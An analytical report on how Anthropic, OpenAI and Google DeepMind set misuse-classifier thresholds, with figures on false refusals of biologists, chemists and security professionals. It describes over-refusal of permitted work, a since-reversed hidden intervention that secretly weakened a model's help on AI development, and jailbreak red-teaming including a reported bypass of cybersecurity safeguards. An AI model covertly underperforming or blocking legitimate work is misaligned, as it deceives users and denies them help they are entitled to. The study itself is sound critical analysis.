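| System | How the researchers set the thresholds | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | to refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
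| Exchange classifier | to refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | first stage: to flag the vast majority of known attacks; second stage: to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | not stated | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The researchers therefore fixed the refusal rate wherever a flag could lead to a refusal, and loosely fixed recall only for the cascade's first stage. The paper reports the final system's rates but gives no rule for choosing either threshold, so the 0.05% refusal rate may have been a target or just the outcome.

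The counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system and the cascade were equally robust, the final system would still come out ahead by at least this much about half the time, by chance. For the exchange classifier and the older pair, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed is about one in four. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

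A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers gives better evidence. The researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many attacks succeeded. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, close to the result for a classifier that needs much more compute, and combining the two reduced the rate further. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the same attacks, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well.

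### Comparing 0.38% with 0.05%

A rate of 0.38% would produce 38,000 false refusals in ten million harmless exchanges, and a rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000. The two rates measure different things, and the new techniques account for little of the difference between them, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop.

Cunningham and colleagues give the earlier system's refusal rate as 0.38%, but Sharma and colleagues reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points over a model that already refused some requests. The earlier system's total refusal rate was therefore higher than 0.38%. This mistake has little effect on the comparison, because the new 0.05% figure also excludes the main model's own refusals.

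The difference in units matters more, because the 0.38 points are a share of conversations, the 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. If each conversation had five queries, blocking one query in 0.38% of conversations would mean blocking only 0.076% of queries.

The table's result for the older design, 0.073%, is in the same unit as the new figure of 0.05%. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 7,300 to 5,000 per ten million queries. More than nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38% and 0.05% lies between two versions of the old design, before the researchers added the exchange classifier or the probe. The change of unit may explain much of the gap between those versions. A tighter budget may also explain much of it, since the researchers had allowed the first version up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations,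 but set the later one to refuse 0.1%.

Even the fall of a third is approximate. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the attack tests and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5, so the traffic probably differed. The researchers measured the final system in a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without blocking anything, so the 5,000 is an estimate of how many queries the system would have refused. It includes any harmful queries that were correctly flagged, although Anthropic describes the rate in its summary as applying to harmless queries.

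Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September 2025, claims that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described the classifiers and by half since the launch of Opus 4. It gives no underlying rates, but the published figures of 0.38%, 0.073% and 0.038% have almost exactly those ratios. If Anthropic used those figures, the tenfold claim has the same problem with units.

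### Better classifiers and different thresholds

If both error rates drop on the same test data, the classifier must have improved, because changing the threshold only moves it along the same precision-recall curve. A better classifier may also miss fewer attacks while refusing at the same rate.

By this standard, the fall from 44% to 1.74% was mostly a real improvement, because recorded attacks also succeeded less often. The longer list of allowed topics probably helped. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without examples from that list, robustness fell sharply, and restoring the examples improved it by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses household chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep refusals within the set limit, so it misses more attacks. Larger classifiers and more training data also caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

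The probe and classifier together were also a real improvement, because they stopped more attacks at a fixed 0.1% refusal rate. The exchange classifier refused fewer production queries than the older pair and had a lower rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts were small, so its improvement is less certain.

Other changes reduced false refusals partly by accepting weaker protection. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, after an average of about 50 hours each. For Opus 4, the company aimed for a lower false positive rate than in the challenge and used smaller classifiers. Anthropic warned that these changes might make the deployed system less robust, so the 50-hour figure can't be applied to the product.

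The last step, from the cascade to the final system, is harder to classify. Production refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while the rate of serious weaknesses fell. A lower threshold alone could produce that pattern, although the tests at a fixed refusal rate suggest that the classifier also improved. The clearest gain was in computation, which fell from 27.8% of the older pair's total with the cascade to 3.5% with the final system.

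A change can also improve the curve for most people and worsen it for a few. In a trial, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would reduce these errors.

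### What the average reveals about biologists and chemists

The averages barely reflect how often scientists are refused, because scientists send only a small share of general traffic. The classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate across all conversations added 3.4 points for WildChat users' chemistry queries, about nine times as much. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. None of the three limits in the refusal budget covered such questions separately, so the thresholds could meet every limit while the system refused about a quarter of advanced chemistry questions.

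The overall false refusal rate limits how high any one group's rate can be. If the overall rate is 0.05% and a group sends a share s of harmless traffic, the group's rate can't exceed 0.05% divided by s. For a small group, this limit is too high to be very reassuring.

| Specialists' share of harmless traffic | Their exchanges per ten million | Highest possible refusal rate for them |
|---|---|---|
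| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the last row, the system could refuse half of specialists' harmless exchanges without pushing the average refusal rate above 0.05%. The true rate for specialists is probably lower, since some false refusals fall on other people. Exam questions are also an imperfect guide to what scientists ask at work. But Cunningham and colleagues give no refusal rate for biologists or chemists. They say the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but not how much more often. Since the probe carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score, the new system could be worse for scientists even if it is better on average.

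Any useful threshold will produce more false positives for scientists than for other users, because questions about toxins or viruses are more likely to resemble a weapons request than questions about holiday plans. The size of this gap also depends on the classifier's ability. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. Using a larger classifier, which takes more computation, could therefore reduce refusals of chemists' harmless questions without letting more attacks through.

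Whether a block counts as an error also depends on who is judging it. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that leaves out some clearly hazardous information. For 72.3% of the questions, the classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer. Anthropic reported this as evidence of good coverage, but the same document counts blocked GPQA biology questions as false positives. A virologist with an ordinary laboratory problem might well consider most of these blocks false refusals.

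Some false positives affect people who have nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that a block can be triggered by encoded data, including the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program's code. This probably happens because Sharma and colleagues trained the original request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. A more precise definition of coded communication would therefore be a better remedy than a higher threshold.

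The same guidance suggests avoiding biology and chemistry where an application doesn't need them, which doesn't help biologists. Blocked users could continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4, but developers who wanted an automatic fallback had to build it themselves. Anthropic also offered exemptions to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. A university laboratory might qualify, but a student working alone would normally have to reword the question or use the older model.

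## OpenAI's and Google's monitors for biological and cyber misuse

OpenAI set the share of relevant content that its first classifier had to catch, whereas Anthropic mostly set a maximum rate of false refusals. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors.

### A topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor

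OpenAI described its monitors for biological misuse in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code. The company had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast topic classifier that checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower language model, called the reasoning monitor, judges whether the content is dangerous. The two check users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

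The reasoning monitor sorts content into categories. "Biological weaponization" is help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" is practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine researchers may also need this kind of help, but the monitor is meant to block it, so refusing their high-risk questions does not count as a false positive. "Low-risk dual use" is general explanation, which the monitor allows.

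In February 2026, OpenAI added a parallel system for cybersecurity with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) puts complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning under high-risk dual use, and malware or stolen credentials under harmful actions.

| Classifier | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology topic classifier, July 2025 | sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
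| Biology reasoning monitor, July 2025 | difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cyber topic classifier, February 2026 | sample resembling ordinary traffic | over 90% | not given |
| Cyber reasoning monitor, users' prompts | difficult cases | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cyber reasoning monitor, model's answers | difficult cases | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI set both topic thresholds to achieve a recall of at least 95% for biology and at least 90% for cybersecurity. In both documents, it says it favoured recall because it "put safety first", and it accepts that the monitors will sometimes block harmless use. It doesn't explain why the minimum is lower for cybersecurity.

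The floors apply to detecting the topic, whether or not the content is dangerous. Of every 1,000 pieces of biology content, the biology classifier would pass 960 to the reasoning monitor, along with about 340 pieces that have nothing to do with biology. Those 340 use computing time but lead to a refusal only if the reasoning monitor also misclassifies them. The 40 biology pieces that the classifier misses never reach the reasoning monitor. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI measured them on different material.

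### How to read a precision of 24%

In the cybersecurity test, about 76% of the answers that the reasoning monitor flagged were acceptable under OpenAI's own policy, a precision of about 24%. The test set was deliberately hard, with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Security experts labelled all of them by hand. Precision could be higher in live traffic because ordinary harmless requests are easier to recognise, or lower because harmful requests are rarer than in the test.

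OpenAI doesn't give the false positive rate, which would be more useful to a user. The published precision of 24.1% and recall of 88.8% aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on b, the harmful share of the test set. The false positive rate is about 2.8 times b / (1 − b). If 5% of the test answers were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. If 20% were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 70%. The harmful share can't have been above about 26%, since the false positive rate would then exceed 100%.

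The reasoning monitor favoured recall but still had many misses. Hired testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content it should have blocked and submitted 279 reports, of which OpenAI confirmed 132 as misses. In a separate campaign of 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks that worked on every example the testers were given. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying partly on its other safeguards, and promised to fix the weaknesses.

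Low precision is also a safety problem. OpenAI lists it among the remaining risks because false positives add to the reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Lowering a threshold to catch more harm can therefore slow the response to that harm.

### Flags that count against an account

OpenAI blocks individual answers and also adds up flags for each account. With ChatGPT agent, automated systems and human experts looked for people trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI could ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. To test the process, the company ran two days of its testers' traffic through it. Every active tester was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. The test included only people who were trying to break the safeguards, so it couldn't measure how often the process would ban someone innocent.

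For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI records strikes against an account and passes serious cases to expert reviewers. Users can be warned, lose advanced cybersecurity features, or be suspended or banned. Because one stray strike does little, adding up strikes protects users against random mistakes, but it protects them less against systematic ones. A penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems and report weaknesses, may send similar requests every day and receive a strike for each. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expects its monitors to flag some valuable work.

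Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can lose access because of one customer. If suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole business, unless it labels each request with an identifier for the person who sent it. If the requests are labelled, OpenAI may cut off only the person who sent the suspicious ones, after warnings and a human review.

Since GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an account's history can also change how the model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model is stricter with accounts judged to be higher risk, refusing them most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that other users receive. This follows from the cost-ratio rule if the earlier flags were correct, because the account's next request is more likely to be harmful, but each mistaken flag makes further false refusals more likely.

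### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

When OpenAI's monitors flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as too risky, they could send it to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, names GPT-5.2 as the fallback and describes a notice to users about the switch, with a feedback command for reporting mistakes. A developer whose harmless request was rerouted still got an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they had chosen.

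OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned on launch day that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its policies and classifiers. OpenAI would therefore do some of the calibration on paying users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back full API access at first, so the early errors would have fallen mainly on people using ChatGPT and Codex directly.

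It is unclear how many people OpenAI rerouted. OpenAI published its announcement and system card on launch day, and neither gives a count. The number can't be estimated from the published precision either, because that was measured on difficult test cases. Estimating the harm would require the number of rerouted users and the share whose requests were harmless.

### Trusted access and the burden of proof

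OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity addresses the problem that defenders and attackers can make the same request. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing the code or attacking it. A better classifier can't fully solve this problem, because the text may not contain the information it needs.

At first, anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity abilities. People who often used the high-risk abilities then had to verify their identity to keep access to them. Once the monitors had detected enough high-risk use, the burden of proof therefore shifted from OpenAI to the user. People whose use the monitors wrongly classify as high-risk may also have to verify their identity. Security researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

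Verification makes a ban harder to escape and should discourage some attackers. A verified user's request is therefore less likely to be harmful, which justifies a higher threshold. But an identity document doesn't show what someone intends, and OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users might pass its vetting and that its identity checks might fail. Honest users who can't or won't verify gain nothing from the programme.

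By the time of GPT-6 Astra, verification made a large difference to how often the model completed defensive tasks. The table shows completion rates for two kinds of these tasks with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, a level of trusted access for defenders.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
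| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An unverified defender can therefore get almost no help in proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI intends this restriction, so these refusals are not classifier errors. Approval doesn't always bring immediate access. According to an OpenAI help page, the owner of an organisation's API account must switch on access for a particular project, and someone who only manages the project can't.

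Individuals can apply to the cybersecurity programme, but the equivalent programme for biology accepts only vetted organisations. If the monitors block a biology student or independent researcher, that person has no comparable way to prove good faith.

### The monitors on GPT-6

OpenAI has kept the two stages and, starting with GPT-5.6, added classifiers that read the main model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. In higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to determine whether to block it or let it continue. A false positive at this point briefly delays the user's answer.

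Activation classifiers also help with the topic check that covers all conversations. Content goes to the reasoning monitor if an activation classifier or the older topic classifier flags it. This raises recall but also sends the monitor more harmless content. For Astra, OpenAI tested the whole hierarchy together and found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI considers less dangerous than Astra, use the safeguards from their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

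OpenAI chose to accept more false positives for Astra, the first model it placed in its highest category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) predicted "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions would come from a separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

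In an outside biology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. If 100,000 live requests resembled those in the test and 100 of them were harmful, Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each additional harmful request stopped. The test doesn't separate the monitors' blocks from the model's own refusals, and OpenAI had retrained the model to refuse more reliably, so the monitors may not account for all of the change.

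### What Google's probe reads

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe uses every token's activations from a single layer, halfway through the model, not the text itself. It checks the request but not the answer.

In the version that Kramár and colleagues selected, a small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then averages the results over windows of ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to some tokens based on its training, and uses the highest average as its score. This design matters for prompts that contain whole collections of code. In very long prompts, it missed 3% of attacks, while a simpler probe that averaged across the entire prompt missed 99%.

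### From weights to a threshold

The probe flags a prompt when its score is above the threshold, τ. To choose τ, the researchers tried different values on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training, and kept the one with the lowest weighted error:

τ* = argmin over τ of [ Σ (wᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ]

Each errorᵢ is an error rate on one kind of material, and wᵢ is its weight:

- 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic
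- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach happened.

Kramár and colleagues explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but accept occasional mistakes on the security questions. They report the selected design's results both with these weights and with the original weight of 1 on missed attacks. The table averages those results over the test sets of each kind.

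| Error | With a weight of 5 on missed attacks | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary traffic | 0.97% | 0.29% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Missed attacks | 16.5% | 28.7% |

Under the current weights, the weighted error for the first column is:

(50 × 0.97 + 2 × 9.1 + 5 × 16.5) / (50 + 2 + 5) = 2.6%

The same sum for the second column gives 2.8%, so the stricter setting is better. With the original weight of 1 on missed attacks, the weighted errors are 1.6% and 0.9%, and the more lenient setting is better. The lower figure in each comparison matches the score in the paper. This calculation checks the settings on test data, whereas the researchers chose the thresholds on the validation set. The two columns may come from different trained copies of the probe, because the team trained 100 copies and kept the one that did best under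 the weights.

In a million requests that include 100 attacks, moving from the lenient setting to the strict one would catch about 12 more attacks and wrongly flag about 6,700 more ordinary prompts, or roughly 560 for each additional attack caught. At this base rate, that ratio is above the limit of about 200 under the original weights but below the limit of about 1,000 under the current ones.

### How much the security questions counted

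The weights apply to error rates, so a false positive on a security professional's question can count more than one in ordinary traffic, despite the much lower weight of 2. If such questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, each false positive among them would count about four times as much.

However, the paper's list of datasets shows no such questions in the validation set. They affected the scores of finished probes, but not the choice of threshold. For that choice, the formula reduces to a weighted average of the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and the share of missed attacks, with weights of 50 and 5. The validation set contained 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks, so one missed attack counted as much as about 1.7 false positives on ordinary prompts.

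The researchers also left coding requests out of the ordinary prompts in the validation set, saving them for the final test so that the threshold would not be tuned to them. This makes the test fairer, but it means that prompts from programmers and security professionals, two groups likely to suffer false positives, had no influence on the threshold. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer security conversations.

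### What a reader can reconstruct

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the threshold | recall floor on the topic; none published for the reasoning monitor | lowest weighted error |
| Stated reason | safety first | attacks are rare, and ordinary users should almost never be flagged |
| False positive rate on ordinary traffic | not given for the 2025 and February 2026 monitors | 0.7% for short coding prompts, 1.2% for very long ones |
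| Effect of a flag | block, weaker model, or action against the account | not specified |
| In use? | yes | the research informed Gemini's probes, but the paper doesn't give their threshold |

Google's paper gives enough information for a reader to check the decision: the weights, the error rates they produced and the results of an alternative. Together, these show how many more false positives came with each additional attack caught. OpenAI's figures for 2025 and early 2026 give only one point on each classifier's precision-recall curve, so a reader can't tell how many more harmless requests the company would have had to block to catch one more harmful one, or how many fewer it would have blocked if it had missed one more.

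Google's paper also omits a number, the base rate of attacks (b). Under the paper's weights, a missed attack counts as much as 0.1 × (1 − b) / b false positives in ordinary traffic. That is about 100 false positives if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is.

OpenAI tells users that a flag can lead to warnings, rerouting or bans, and describes the route back through trusted access. Kramár and colleagues say only that a flag can trigger some form of "misuse mitigation". A false positive rate of about 1% might be tolerable if a flag led to a second check, but if it made Gemini refuse to answer, there would be nearly 10,000 false refusals per million ordinary requests.

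## Claude Fable 5: how Anthropic set the boundary and moved it

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic made several changes to what Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and gave a reason for each. Some changes moved the threshold and others changed the scope, but Anthropic didn't always specify which in its announcements.

### The launch settings

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and came with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests in every area except AI development went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the next most capable model, and the user got a notice.

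Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company put robustness and coverage first and planned to improve precision after the launch. In August, Anthropic estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing early spared every user that delay, but the false refusals mainly affected people with questions about biology, chemistry or computer security, who got a weaker model.

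The biology and chemistry classifier had by far the widest scope. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Gene therapy researchers need that skill, and so would someone designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

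When a student's question about cell division went to Opus, the cause was a deliberate policy, and a more accurate classifier would have sent it there too. This effect is hard to see in the launch figure of less than 5% of sessions, because biology makes up a small part of what people ask.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered the early stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, as well as the exploitation of software flaws. With blocking switched on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers searched for a universal jailbreak for more than 1,000 hours and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

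The consequences of a flag depended on how a person reached the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically. Developers using the company's main programming interface got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had opted in to fallback or built it themselves. The same false positive could give one person a slightly weaker answer and stop another person's software from working.

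### Hidden safeguards and the reversal of 11 June

The safeguard on AI development worked differently at first. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quotes the original system card as describing interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build the systems that train them or to design specialised chips. The card stated that users would not see these interventions, so someone whose request the classifier flagged would get deliberately weaker help without being told.

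Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but classifiers would also restrain the people most willing to ignore those terms.

Anthropic reversed the decision on 11 June after an outcry. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for it, in statements reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

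Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users who can see when a classifier acts can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible classifier has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden one gives attackers no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and release it quickly with very few false positives. By the same reasoning, a visible safeguard that offers the same protection will flag more harmless requests, and Anthropic was now prepared to accept that.

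A low false positive rate is a weak defence of a hidden safeguard, because each mistake does more damage than it would if the safeguard were visible. A researcher who gets a poor answer may abandon a sound idea or spend days looking for a fault in their own code. They can't rephrase the request, switch models or complain, because they don't know anything has happened. Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice, so only Anthropic could check its claim about how rare they are. Even users the classifier never flagged would have reason to wonder whether a weak answer was deliberate.

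Anthropic made the safeguard visible and left its scope largely unchanged. Willison welcomed the reversal but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether, an objection the visible fallback doesn't address.

### The suspension and the reported bypass

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) links the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

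Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. The company concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

The government's view is less clear. Officials imposed the controls three days after the launch, which suggests that they thought the risk was serious, but Anthropic's account contains no official assessment of the bypass. Anthropic does say that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole and applies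 to both the old and new versions, so it doesn't explain why the government acted.

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also highlighted this figure. It is the classifier's recall on one known technique and can't be used to predict how the classifier would handle a different one.

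The tradeoff was more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase when it announced the classifier but did not say how large it was.

If Anthropic's assessment of the bypass is right, the new classifier prevented very little harm. It sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a person whose request was flagged could still get the same help unless Opus's own safeguards blocked it. Under the cost-ratio rule, preventing so little harm would justify hardly any false refusals.

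One argument for the change is that an attacker might have developed the method into something worse. Another is that the suspension had cut off every user for more than two weeks. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the government's reaction can hurt the company even if the answer itself is nearly harmless. Anthropic had good reason to take that into account, and its users benefited from getting the model back. But the change also led to more false refusals for programmers with ordinary debugging questions.

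### The safety margin

Anthropic explained why it considered the bypass minor by describing its safety margin in cybersecurity. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic's diagram arranges cybersecurity requests from harmless to harmful. Clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of software exploits, are at one end. Ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are next to them and could serve either attack or defence. The safety margin comes next and contains requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The classifier blocks all three groups and allows only the clearly harmless requests beyond the margin.

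| Row | What it shows | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | the usual safety margin | blocks some harmless requests to catch more harmful ones |
| B | Fable 5's much wider margin | blocks many more harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones |
| C | a minor jailbreak, which gets answers to requests in the margin and sometimes to ambiguous ones | very unlikely to cause harm |
| D | a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific harmful behaviour | usually low to moderate severity |
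| E | a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours | most serious; none known for Fable 5 on 30 June |

Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering the threshold. It catches more harmful requests that look harmless, and it makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. To get it past a threshold of 0.5, or even odds, an attacker has to find wording that cuts the odds by a factor of 9. Lowering the threshold to 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, raises that factor to 81. But the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

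The diagram has no scale, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests fall inside the margin or how many more harmful ones the margin catches. Anthropic could have drawn the same diagram whether it considered a missed harmful request 10 times or 10,000 times as bad as a blocked harmless one. The diagram also orders requests by how harmful they are, while a real classifier can act only on its own score. A harmless debugging question that the classifier scores as very harmful would be blocked even with no margin.

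Anthropic placed the Amazon bypass in row C, although the diagram uses searching for vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request, and the Amazon researchers also got the model to demonstrate an exploit. The classification is defensible because row C allows for some ambiguous behaviour, but it depends on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. A government that judged the model's answer by its content alone could reasonably place it further towards the harmful end.

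### The government's continuing influence

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard for judging jailbreaks. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first version scored each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
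- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first question. A shared scale might therefore have prevented the suspension, or at least given both sides something specific to disagree about. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed their severity. None of the four questions covers how many harmless requests such a defence would block, so a company could follow the scale exactly and still respond to a modest jailbreak with a fix that blocks a great many of them.

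Anthropic also promised selected government bodies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a wide release. It will also let them test new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak. Officials can therefore ask for a stricter boundary before the public has used a model and experienced its false refusals.

This arrangement could make the classifiers stronger, since government testers may find weaknesses that Anthropic missed. It also adds pressure to block more requests, because officials would face criticism if a model helped with a serious attack, but probably not if a classifier interrupted a programmer. Export controls are a much heavier penalty than any a user can impose on Anthropic for a false refusal.

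The US government also has a say in who may cross the boundary. Anthropic developed its later access programme for life scientists in partnership with the government, and in September the two were still coordinating on extending Mythos 5.1 beyond a set of US organisations.

### The August change to biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%, according to its own tests. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

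People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design because it considered them dual-use. It accepted that Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) describes the earlier over-blocking as a running joke and quotes one observer who was still complaining after the update.

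Anthropic illustrated the change with a second diagram, in which the classifier's boundary moves towards the harmful end and leaves more harmless requests on the allowed side. The main change Anthropic describes is to the written rules and the training data, so the classifier was learning a narrower scope. A higher threshold would look similar in the diagram, but Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it also moved the threshold.

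Unlike a higher threshold, new rules and retraining can remove many false positives without increasing missed harm, if the new classifier can distinguish a question about a fever from one about growing a virus. A patient who still gets a fallback when asking about a blood test needs a better classifier or a higher threshold, while a virologist whose request is still blocked needs Anthropic to change the scope again or grant an exemption.

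Anthropic included the launch-time blocks on basic biology in its safety margin and called them false positives, though it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. These refusals were mistakes only under the August policy. Part of the 85% reduction therefore comes from Anthropic changing its mind about which requests Fable 5 should answer.

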